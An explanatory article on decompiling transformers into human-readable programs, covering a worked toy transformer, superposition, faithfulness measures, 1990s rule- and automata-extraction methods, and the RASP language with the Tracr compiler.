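# Decompiling transformers into human-readable executable programs

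## What it means to turn a neural network back into a program

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers choose the layout of the calculation, called the architecture, and an automatic procedure called training uses many examples to adjust the weights so that the network gives better answers. Nobody writes down how the trained network reaches its answers. Decompiling a network means working out such a method from the weights and writing it as a program that computes the same thing and that a person can read and run.

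The term "decompiling" comes from software, where a compiler translates readable source code into machine code and a decompiler works backwards from machine code to source. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) took this as the model for studying transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compared a network's weights to the compiled binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, and its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to the program's memory.

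### One input through a one-layer transformer

The parts of a transformer are easiest to see in one small enough to work through by hand. This example uses a toy transformer with hand-picked weights and no training. Its task is to output the most frequent letter in a string of a's, b's and c's, and the input is "bba".

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments in a language model and single letters here. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, so a becomes (1, 0, 0), b becomes (0, 1, 0) and c becomes (0, 0, 1). A second matrix normally adds a vector for each position, so later steps can tell the first token from the third. Order doesn't affect counting, so those position vectors are zero in the toy. The sum of the token and position vectors is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every later part of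 the model reads from and adds to. At the third position, it starts as (1, 0, 0).

An attention head then moves information between positions. It multiplies each position's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that sum to one, and the head adds up the values in those proportions. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the toy, the query and key matrices are all zeros, so every score is equal and the third position takes a third from each letter. The value matrix multiplies each vector by 6. The head averages (0, 6, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (6, 0, 0) to get (2, 4, 0), and adds it to the residual stream, which becomes (3, 4, 0).

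The next step is the MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. It computes W₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the residual stream, the W's and b's are weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The toy's MLP subtracts 3 from each coordinate, clips at zero and adds the result to the original vector, which turns (3, 4, 0) into (3, 5, 0). Finally, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score per token, called a logit. The logits for a, b and c are 3, 5 and 0, so the network outputs b.

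A real model has many heads in each layer and many layers (GPT-3 has 96), but the residual stream at any depth still equals the original embedding plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far (Barez, Wu et al., *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

The toy example leaves out layer normalization. Before a head or an MLP reads the residual stream, most transformers subtract the mean of the vector's coordinates, divide by their standard deviation, and apply a learned scale and shift. The divisor changes with every input, so the effect of one coordinate depends on all the others, which makes the calculation hard to write as separate steps. Researchers usually fold the fixed part into neighbouring weights and either ignore the divisor or replace it with a constant.

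### What decompilation adds

A forward pass, one run of the network from input to output, is already an executable program. Its code is short, but the billions of numbers it uses make it hard to understand. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls any part of a network a "trivial interpretation" of itself, which is exact but of little use.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) measure the gap between an exact program and a readable one. They trained two transformers to find the most frequent character in a string, then translated each exactly into a variant of RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The program for the one-layer network had 56 lines, and the one for the four-layer network had 16,201,616. Pruning whatever had little causal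 effect on the output reduced each program to three lines.

Fewer lines help only if the variables in them mean something. Olah's example is the statement y = x + 5, which conveys nothing until one knows what x and y are. Someone reverse engineering a binary has no names to go by and must first decide which stretches of memory belong together. Olah regards the equivalent job in a network, breaking the activations into pieces that a person can understand separately, as arguably the central task. In the toy it is trivial, since each coordinate holds the score of one letter, and the whole network reduces to this:

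```python
def toy(s):
    score = {c: 6 * s.count(c) / len(s) + (c == s[-1])
             for c in "abc"}
    return max(score, key=score.get)
```

For "bba" the scores are 3, 4 and 0, the same as in the residual stream after the attention head. The program omits the MLP because that step stretches the high scores without changing their order. The program also exposes a flaw that is hard to spot in the matrices. The term `c == s[-1]` gives the last letter a bonus of 1, left over from its embedding. On "bbbbaaa" this bonus is larger than the lead of "b", so the network outputs "a".

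There are more than five billion strings of up to twenty letters from this alphabet, and a few lines of code cover them all. According to Olah, reverse engineering is possible because code describes behaviour over an enormous space of inputs without listing them.

### Superposition

Trained networks rarely store each quantity in its own coordinate. Every part of a transformer reads the residual stream through a matrix, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour (layer normalization aside). A rotated version of the toy model would give the same answers, but each letter's score would be spread over all three coordinates. Finding the right directions would recover the separate scores.

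Decompiling is harder when a network stores more features than it has coordinates, which researchers call superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which two features, each 0 or 1, are stored in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are present. Then h is zero, as if neither were present. If the features occur independently, each with probability p, this error has probability p². For features present in one input out of twenty, storing twice as many features therefore causes an error on only one input in 400.

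Networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept only the two most important. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored extra ones along overlapping directions, which caused some interference between them.

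When a network stores two features in a single value, h = f₁ − f₂, a decompiler must sacrifice either accuracy or readability. A program with a separate true-or-false variable for each feature is easy to read, but its behavior differs from the network's whenever both features occur. Keeping h makes the program exact but leaves it with a variable that has two meanings. This choice could arise thousands of times in a wide layer.

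The extent of superposition in large models is less certain. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites as direct evidence the millions of features that researchers have extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model with far fewer dimensions than features. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition a hypothesis for large language models, because the extraction methods can find interpretable features even where there is none. Either way, neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common, so variables cannot be named neuron by neuron.

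### Same outputs, same steps, readable text

People want a decompiled program to produce the same outputs as the network, compute them by the same steps, and be readable. A program can meet some of these aims without meeting the others, as even the toy example shows.

For outputs the usual measure is match accuracy, the share of tested inputs on which program and network agree. Huang and colleagues count an input as a match only if the top prediction agrees at every position that counted in training, and they treat 90% as success. Functional equivalence is a stronger property: the same output on every input in a stated domain. The domain matters a good deal. Here are two programs that a person might offer as simpler accounts of the toy network:

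```python
def count_letters(s):
    return max("abc", key=s.count)

def sort_letters(s):
    best, longest, run, prev = "", 0, 0, ""
    for ch in sorted(s):
        run = run + 1 if ch == prev else 1
        if run > longest:
            best, longest = ch, run
        prev = ch
    return best
```

`count_letters` agrees with the network on every string of up to five letters that has a single most frequent letter. On the 128 seven-letter strings made of a's and b's, it disagrees 30 times because of the bonus for the last letter, and its match accuracy falls to 77%. Testing only those shorter strings would have given 100%. Establishing equivalence over a large domain requires a formal proof or a check of every case, because sampling alone can miss disagreements.

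The two programs give the same output for every non-empty string, so no test of outputs could show which is closer to the network. `count_letters` counts the letters, while `sort_letters` sorts them and looks for the longest run. The network's activations contain a vector of letter frequencies and nothing that resembles a sorted string, so `count_letters` roughly follows the network's steps and `sort_letters` does not. Faithfulness is the degree to which a program follows those steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls it explanatory faithfulness and requires the intermediate values of the explanation to match the activations layer by layer. The paper distinguishes it from behavioural faithfulness, which is agreement of outputs. Others use the word more loosely. Huang and colleagues call a program "causally faithful"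 once its match accuracy reaches 90%, which is a test of outputs, although their programs do start from an exact translation of the network's steps.

In a stricter test, the experimenter changes a variable in the program, makes the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checks whether the two outputs still agree. Even this test may not single out one program. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively. They tested two incompatible algorithms, and each passed the intervention test perfectly at several places in the network. So passing the accepted tests does not prove that a program is the true account of a network's steps, at least in networks this small, even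 if Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that there is only one such account.

Readability has no agreed measure. Huang and colleagues count lines of code, which is a rough guide at best. A lookup table of 363 entries would reproduce the toy on all strings of up to five letters, and each entry would be easy to read, but a reader would learn no method from it. The raw forward pass matches the network in both outputs and steps, and its only failing is that it is hard to read. `count_letters` is the most readable program here, but it gives the wrong answer for "bbbbaaa".

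### Routes to a program

The most direct approach, which Huang and colleagues take, is to translate a network that was trained in the usual way. This approach applies to the kind of network people actually use, but training may not have produced a short program to find.

Other researchers change the network so that it is easy to translate. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models and compilers, describes a modified transformer that can be converted automatically into readable Python after training. *Weights to Code* (2026) uses an architecture called the Discrete Transformer for the same purpose. The resulting program describes only the modified network and doesn't show how an ordinary one trained on the same task works.

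Another model can also do the decompiling, either a decompiler trained on examples of programs paired with weights or a general language model given a prompt. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, without letting them run it. Each model wrote a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But a language model had also written the network, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, so it contained a tidy program to recover. When the researchers trained networks on three new games, the one model they report on mostly identified where things were on the board and missed how the game worked.

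### Why people want the program

One reason to decompile a network is to find out what it has learned. It may have learned a method that its makers do not know, which they could then learn by reading the program. For this purpose, a few minor errors in the program do little harm.

Auditing has stricter requirements. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering would help explain known safety problems in language models and identify new ones. Barez and colleagues list the cases where outside testing is not enough: detecting an intention that does not show in the outputs, guaranteeing behaviour beyond the tested inputs, and proving that a model lacks some capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. An auditor therefore needs a program that is faithful to the model even on rare inputs, because one that matches on 90% of samples could omit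 the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

Someone who wants to run the program in place of the network can ignore the internal steps, so `sort_letters` would serve as well as `count_letters`. Goworek and colleagues' decompiled Breakout programs averaged 502.9 over 1,000 games, the same as the network. But Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), did not expect any researcher to write a strong language model in it or in any other programming language. Huang and colleagues also doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied, though they think it plausible that such a model contains short sub-programs for particular tasks.

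## Rule extraction from neural networks since the 1990s

Researchers tried to extract readable programs from neural networks long before transformers existed. In 1988 Stephen Gallant built expert systems around small networks and added a routine that explained their conclusions as if-then rules. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, dates the field to this work. Dozens of methods followed in the 1990s. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found that most methods suit only shallow networks, which have few layers between input and output.

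Rule extraction usually produces a set of rules of the form "if x₁ is true and x₂ is false, then class 1". Such a set is an executable program, but it has no loops or memory, so it can handle only inputs of a fixed size.

### Decompositional and pedagogical extraction

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the scheme that surveys of the field still use to sort methods. It mainly divides them by how much of the network they examine. A decompositional method uses the weights to derive a rule for each hidden and output unit, then combines these into rules that lead from input to output. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and fits rules to its outputs. An eclectic method examines the units but writes rules directly from input to output.

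The same survey set four criteria for judging the rules. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the rules classify correctly. Fidelity is another name for match accuracy and is not the same as faithfulness. Rules are consistent if the sets extracted after different training runs give the same classifications. Comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

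Zhou pointed out that accuracy and fidelity can conflict. When the network misclassifies an input, an extracted rule can either copy the mistake and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Zhou recommended ignoring fidelity when the goal is a good, readable classifier and ignoring accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. Decompilation aims to understand the network, but much of the early work on rule extraction pursued both goals at once, which affects how its results should be read.

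### From weights to "at least 2 of these 3"

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) described a decompositional method called M-of-N. Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and subtracts a threshold, called the bias. A logistic function then turns the result into an activation between 0 and 1. The method assumes that every activation is close to 0 or 1, so each unit can be treated as either on or off. Extraction then means finding which combinations of inputs push the weighted sum past the bias.

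The obvious way to find a unit's rules is to try every subset of its links. A unit with 7 links has 128 subsets, but one with 40 has more than a trillion, so earlier researchers limited the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule but, as Towell and Shavlik report, still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

M-of-N avoids most of this search by treating links with similar weights as interchangeable. The algorithm first clusters the links into a unit by weight and gives every link in a cluster the cluster's average. In the paper's example, a unit with seven inputs ends up with three links of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. Suppose that its bias is 11. The four weak links together can add at most 4.4. With one strong input on, the sum is at most 10.5 and the unit stays off. With two strong inputs on, the sum is at least 12.2 and the unit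 is on. Since the weak links can never change the outcome, the algorithm deletes them, which leaves a rule that fits on one line:

```python
unit = (p + q + r) >= 2    # at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs
```

Any bias between 10.5 and 12.2 gives the same rule. A subset search on this unit would return three rules, one for each pair of strong inputs, and the reader would have to notice the pattern.

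Most units are more complicated. If two clusters remain, the rule keeps its weights at first. In the paper's example, A is true if 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. The algorithm then looks for equivalent rules without weights. Here it finds three, which make A true if these conditions hold: two from the first group, one from the first and two from the second, or all of X, Y and Z. If the rewrite would take more than five rules, the algorithm keeps the weighted rule.

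The procedure also changes the network. It removes links that cannot affect the result, as well as clusters that were never needed to classify a training example correctly but might matter on other inputs. It then retrains the biases to compensate. The final rules match this edited network exactly but only approximate the original.

Towell and Shavlik had an unusual advantage in naming their variables, because each important unit in their network stood for a named concept before training. They built the network by translating rules from biology textbooks and papers, then trained it on examples and extracted the revised rules. They assumed that training would not change what a unit meant, and reported that the meanings were usually quite stable.

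One of their tasks was to distinguish 53 promoters, short stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, from 53 other sequences. M-of-N turned a network with about 3,000 links into nine rules, while a subset search produced an average of 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. The extracted rules also showed that the network had learned to ignore the textbook rules about the twist of the DNA helix, which suggested that the twist matters less than biologists had thought.

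On the training examples, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for a second task, finding the points where cells cut and rejoin genetic sequences. Rules from the subset search agreed with it 86 to 87% of the time. But on examples the network got wrong, the M-of-N rules matched its answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for the second task. The rules classified well but did not reproduce most of the network's mistakes, which an auditor would most want to see.

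### A decision tree grown from the network's answers

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik took the pedagogical approach with an algorithm called TREPAN. It produces a decision tree, a series of questions about the input that ends in a classification. Ordinary tree-learning programs work from a fixed set of examples, so they have few left when they choose the questions near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN can generate as many new inputs as it needs and run the network to label them.

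The algorithm first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's answers. It then expands the tree one node at a time. At each node, it collects at least 1,000 inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path from the root, generating inputs when there are too few in the training data. It picks the question that best separates the classes, then tries to improve it by adding conditions. For example, it might change "2 of {a, b}" to "2 of {a, b, c}", or "2 of {a, b, c}" to "3 of {a, b, c, d}". It stops expanding a branch when the inputs there almost certainly all belong to one class. In the experiments, the tree was limited to 15 internal nodes.

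To decide which node to expand next, TREPAN computes

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the tree's current agreement with the network on them. A node that receives 20% of inputs and gets 70% of them right scores 0.06. A node that receives 1% of inputs and gets every one wrong scores only 0.01. The formula makes good use of a small tree, but a network's behaviour on rare inputs comes last and may never get a branch.

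Craven and Shavlik tested the algorithm on networks with at most 40 hidden units in a single layer. They compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree from the training data without any network.

| Task | Examples | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes (TREPAN / C4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 / 17.5 |
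| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 / 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 / 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 / 20.1 |

The fidelity figures come from examples held back from training, a better test than agreement on training data. They still need a baseline, because two good classifiers agree on most inputs by both being right. If the promoter network and its tree had made unrelated mistakes, they would have agreed on about 81% of sequences, so 85.7% is a modest result. For the voting task, the same calculation gives 84%, well below the measured 95.9%.

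TREPAN works on any classifier because it doesn't use the model's weights. For the same reason, its trees don't show how a network reaches its answers. Another weakness is that TREPAN generates inputs by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, so it can query the network on combinations that never occur in practice and use part of a small tree to fit them.

### Automata from recurrent networks

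Rules and trees of this kind can't describe a network that reads sequences of arbitrary length. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector, its hidden state, after each symbol. The natural program to extract is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states, a table giving the next state for each state and symbol, and a list of accepting states. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues extended the 1995 scheme to recurrent networks in *Truth will come to light* (1998). They put automata extraction in a separate class, "compositional", because it works on the whole hidden state rather than on single units.

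Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, relied on the observation that the hidden states of a well-trained network form clusters, which might correspond to the states of an automaton. Their algorithm divides each neuron's range into q equal intervals, which splits the hidden-state space of N neurons into qᴺ cells. Starting from the initial state, it feeds the network each possible symbol, records which cell the new state falls in, and repeats this from each new cell. The first hidden state to reach a cell represents the whole cell. When no new cells appear, the cells and the transitions between them form an automaton, and a standard procedure merges the states that behave identically.

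In their small example, a network with two neurons accepts strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row. With q = 3 there are nine cells, and the search reaches six of them. Merging leaves the smallest automaton for the task, which has four states and amounts to this program:

```python
def accepts(string):
    state = 0                  # how many 0s in a row so far
    for symbol in string:
        if state < 3:
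            state = state + 1 if symbol == "0" else 0
    return state < 3
```

The algorithm supplies only numbered states and a table. A person still has to work out that the state is a count of zeros.

Different values of q can produce different automata from the same network. Omlin and Giles chose the smallest one that classified the whole training set correctly. They tested this on 25 networks of eight neurons, each trained on 1,000 strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton. The networks misclassified 4.59% of new strings 1,000 symbols long, the chosen automata 0.02%, and the other automata that fitted the training set 4.41%.

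This result is good for recovering the original language but poor for decompilation. The networks' hidden states drifted on long strings, which an automaton's states can't do, so the automata and their networks must have disagreed on at least 4.5% of the long strings on average. Choosing an automaton by its fit to the training labels favors one that corrects the network's errors.

The number of cells was another obstacle. With 50 neurons and only two intervals each, there are about a million billion cells. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who later introduced RASP, replaced the fixed grid with a method that divides the space only where necessary. It builds on L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether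 the target accepts a particular string. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, on which string it fails.

Running the network on a string shows whether the network accepts it. Checking whether a proposed automaton matches the network is much harder, and no algorithm can do it for all recurrent networks. Weiss and colleagues approximate this check by building a second, cruder automaton from the network's hidden states, which are all grouped into a single cell at first. Their method explores the two automata in parallel until it finds a conflict, then runs the network on the strings involved. If the L\* automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample and L\* revises its proposal. If the cruder automaton is wrong, the method splits one of its cells and continues. Every state in the final L\* automaton therefore reflects a difference in how the network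 treats some strings. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out, but agreement doesn't prove that either is equivalent to the network.

The method recovered the right automaton every time, in under two seconds, from networks trained on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages used as a benchmark in the field. For networks trained on random ten-state automata, most of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and agreed with the network on at least 99.8% of test strings, even at length 1,000. The grid method, run on the same networks with two intervals per neuron, did not finish within 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states.

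One of the networks on which the method failed had learned to recognize simple email addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The method soon found that this network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem". After about three minutes, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training set was close to chance. The next round of refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. Random sampling found none of these errors in 400 seconds, so the search was useful for auditing even though it produced no usable program.

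This method is closest to the eclectic category in the 1995 scheme. It examines hidden states to find promising test strings, but the states of the final automaton come from L\*, which always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far. These states need not match anything stored in the network. The cells of Omlin and Giles, by contrast, are regions of the hidden space, so a researcher could check whether the network passes through them in the order the automaton predicts.

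### Why the methods stayed small

Some of the difficulty is mathematical. Zhou cites a 1996 result by Mostefa Golea that extracting rules from a trained network is in many cases NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it for every network without its running time growing faster than any polynomial in the network's size. Training a network first does not avoid this difficulty, because learning the rules directly from data is often NP-hard too.

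Even checking whether a given rule holds for a ReLU network is hard. Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that the problem is co-NP-complete for both simple if-then rules and M-of-N rules. The proof converts a logical formula into a network whose output, for inputs between 0 and 1, reaches 1 only if some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. The rule "the output stays below 1" then holds exactly when no such choice exists, which is known to be hard to decide. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but showing that there are none may take an exponential search.

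These are worst-case results, so fast methods are still possible if they accept restrictions or errors. M-of-N averages weights and drops links, which keeps its running time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of links per unit. Alexander and Mozer compared a unit's weights with templates for particular logical expressions, which takes only linear time for plain "and" and "or" rules. Neither shortcut makes the program shorter. A decompositional method writes at least one rule for every unit it keeps, so a layer of thousands of units gives thousands of rules. TREPAN's limit of 15 nodes keeps the tree readable for a network of any size but reduces fidelity.

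*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) applies a later version of M-of-N to image networks. It measures a rule's complexity by how long the rule would be if written out with only "and" and "or". The rule "2 of 3" has a complexity of 6, since it expands into three pairs, while "10 of 20" has a complexity of more than 1.8 million. The method minimizes the rule's error plus a penalty for complexity. With no penalty, it picks the most accurate rule at any length, and with a large enough penalty, it picks a trivial one, such as "always true".

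Superposition is a more basic problem for decompositional extraction, which requires units that are on or off and that each mean one thing. More recent decompilers are still decompositional but use different units of analysis. Huang and colleagues work with whole attention heads and MLPs. MIPS, which turns small recurrent networks into Python, starts by finding discrete values in the hidden states, as Omlin and Giles did. Another idea from the 1990s is to change the network or its training so that rules are easier to extract. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call this constrained extraction, and transformers built to be convertible are a later example of it. Pedagogical extraction is now found mainly in "model-agnostic" explanation tools, which work on any model because they use only its inputs and outputs.

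## RASP and Tracr: compiling programs into transformer weights

Finite automata suit recurrent networks, but a transformer handles all positions of its input at once. Transformers had no matching kind of program until 2021, when Weiss and colleagues designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Others then built compilers that turn RASP programs into weights, a process that *The New Compiler Stack* calls "neural compilation". Decompilers need transformers whose programs are already known, and compilation supplies them.

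### Select, aggregate and count

The basic value in RASP is a sequence with one entry for each input token. The language provides `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Elementwise operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does, so `indices + 1` turns [0, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3].

Only attention moves information between positions, and RASP splits it into two operations. `select` compares every key with every query and returns a table of true and false values, with a row for each query and a column for each key. `aggregate` then averages, for each row, the values in the columns marked true. A further operation, `selector_width`, counts the true entries in each row. In Python the three look like this:

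```python
def select(keys, queries, condition):
    return [[condition(k, q) for k in keys] for q in queries]

def aggregate(table, values):
    result = []
    for row in table:
        chosen = [v for v, true in zip(values, row) if true]
        result.append(sum(chosen) / len(chosen) if chosen else 0)
    return result

def selector_width(table):
    return [sum(row) for row in table]
```

RASP leaves out operations that a transformer cannot perform. A condition can use only one key and one query at a time, because an attention score depends on only those two vectors. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers.

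### The histogram program

The histogram program reports, at each position, how often that position's token occurs in the whole input:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same)
```

On the input "abbab", `select` produces the table below (1 means true), and `selector_width` adds up each row.

| Query | a | b | b | a | b | `hist` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
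| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

An attention head can average but not count, so `selector_width` computes the count from an average. If the input starts with a marker, §, the head attends to the marker as well as to the matching tokens, and it reads the value 1 from the marker and 0 from everything else. With w matches, the average is 1/(1 + w), which is 1/3 for each "a" and 1/4 for each "b". The MLP then computes 1/x − 1, which recovers the counts 2 and 3. The whole program fits in one layer with one head. Without a marker, the first letter serves as the marker, and a second head has to check whether that letter is itself a match.

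### How well the programs predicted trained transformers

A RASP program implies a size for the transformer that runs it, because each `aggregate` needs an attention head in a later layer than the ones that compute its inputs. To test whether this size is enough, Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks and trained four transformers of the implied size on each task, using sequences of up to 100 tokens. The best of the four scored above 99.5% on seven tasks and 96% on the eighth, which was to list the distinct tokens in order of frequency.

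They also trained smaller transformers to see whether the size was necessary. The table gives average accuracies. "Double histogram" means counting, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. The program for two bracket types relies on an operation that plain RASP lacks.

| Task | Implied layers / heads | Implied size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads | One head fewer |
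|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 2 / 1 | 99.9% | 23.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Double histogram | 2 / 2 | 99.0% | 40.5% | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| Histogram, no marker | 1 / 2 | 99.9% | – | – | 91.9% |
| Tokens by frequency | 3 / 2 | 93.9% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| Brackets, one type | 2 / 1 | 99.3% | 96.9% | 96.4% | – |
| Brackets, two types | 3 / 1 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 94.1% | – |
| Sort | 2 / 1 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% | – |

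The prediction was tight for reversing and for the double histogram. Removing a layer lowered accuracy by only a few points for brackets and by almost nothing for sorting. The RASP program for sorting counts how many tokens belong before each token, then moves the token to that place, which takes two layers. The one-layer networks instead spread their attention fairly evenly over the input. Weiss and colleagues concluded that these networks relied on the fixed alphabet of 100 symbols, since one head can count every symbol and the counts then determine which symbol belongs at each position. The RASP program works for an alphabet of any size.

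Even at the implied size, most networks did not follow the program. Weiss and colleagues compared attention patterns by eye and found a full match only for the histogram with a marker. Reversing matched only in the second layer, where the head attended to the opposite end of the sequence, as the program does. In the first layer, the program attends evenly to every position to work out the length, but the trained head favoured the last position. The other six tasks showed no match.

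For three of those six, the researchers trained new networks with a penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns. These networks scored at least 99%, and their attention resembled the program's. So a transformer could run the programs and could learn them when trained with the penalty, but ordinary training had produced something else. Guessing a network's program from its task and size will therefore often give the wrong answer.

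### From program to weights with Tracr

Weiss and colleagues worked out the layout of the transformer for each program but not its weights. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented a compiler that also produces the weights. They wanted to test interpretability tools on networks whose mechanism is known, and compared existing practice to inventing a microscope without ever pointing it at a familiar object.

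Tracr first traces the program into a graph that runs from the inputs to the output, with a node for each operation. It then lists the values that each variable could take. The list is finite because the user fixes the alphabet and the maximum input length. For example, if the histogram program's input is at most five letters long, `hist` cannot exceed 5.

Each variable gets its own coordinates in the residual stream and keeps them through every layer, even where no operation needs them. A categorical variable, such as a token, has one coordinate per possible value, set to 1 for the current value and 0 for the others. A numerical variable has a single coordinate.

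An attention matrix comes directly from the condition in `select`. Its entry for a given query value and key value is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. For `tokens == tokens` with the letters a and b, this is

| | key a | key b |
|---|---|---|
| query a | 1 | 0 |
| query b | 0 | 1 |

Softmax attention weights always sum to 1, even when no token meets the condition, so Tracr requires a start marker on every input. The marker's score is 1 if the head should always include it, as counting requires. Otherwise it is 1/2, so that the head attends to the marker only when no other token qualifies. Tracr then multiplies all scores by 100. For the first "a" in "§abbab", the marker and the two a's score 100 and the b's score 0. After softmax, the marker and the a's each get a third of the attention, and each b gets about 10⁻⁴⁴. The head writes 1/3 into its output coordinate.

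The MLPs for categorical variables are lookup tables. If an operation has two inputs, the table needs an entry for every pair of values, so two variables with 100 values each require 10,000 entries. For numerical variables, the MLP divides the range into buckets around the values that can occur and assigns an output to each bucket. In the histogram program, for example, the MLP turns 1/3 into 2.

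Tracr assigns these parts to layers by finding the longest chain of operations leading to each one and putting parts that can run in parallel in the same layer. This method is a heuristic, so the resulting model is correct but sometimes deeper than necessary. Because attention and MLP layers must alternate, some layers do nothing. Tracr does all this in an intermediate language called Craft, where each coordinate is labeled with the name of its variable. It then converts the Craft model into plain weight matrices for a standard transformer without layer normalization.

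Some RASP programs must be rewritten before Tracr can compile them. RASP lets a programmer join two selectors with "and" or "or", but an attention head has only one score per pair of positions. Adding the scores of two conditions works for "and". A position that meets both conditions gets a score of 2, a position that meets only one gets a 1, and after multiplication by 100, softmax gives almost no weight to the 1s. Adding fails for "or" because positions that meet only one condition should also receive attention. Lindner and colleagues proved that, apart from special cases, no attention matrix can compute "or" for conditions on separate variables. A programmer can instead combine the variables into one, but the combined variable needs a coordinate for every combination of values. With such changes, Tracr could compile a program for every task that Weiss and colleagues had described.

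### Compression changed the program

Tracr's weights are wasteful. One of its example programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input and only two hold the variables that the program computes. Lindner and colleagues tried to compress the stream into fewer coordinates, both to make the model more realistic and to see how superposition arises in a network with a known program. They used a single matrix to translate between the full stream and the smaller one whenever a layer read from or wrote to it. They froze all the other weights and trained this matrix to preserve the final output and the output of every layer.

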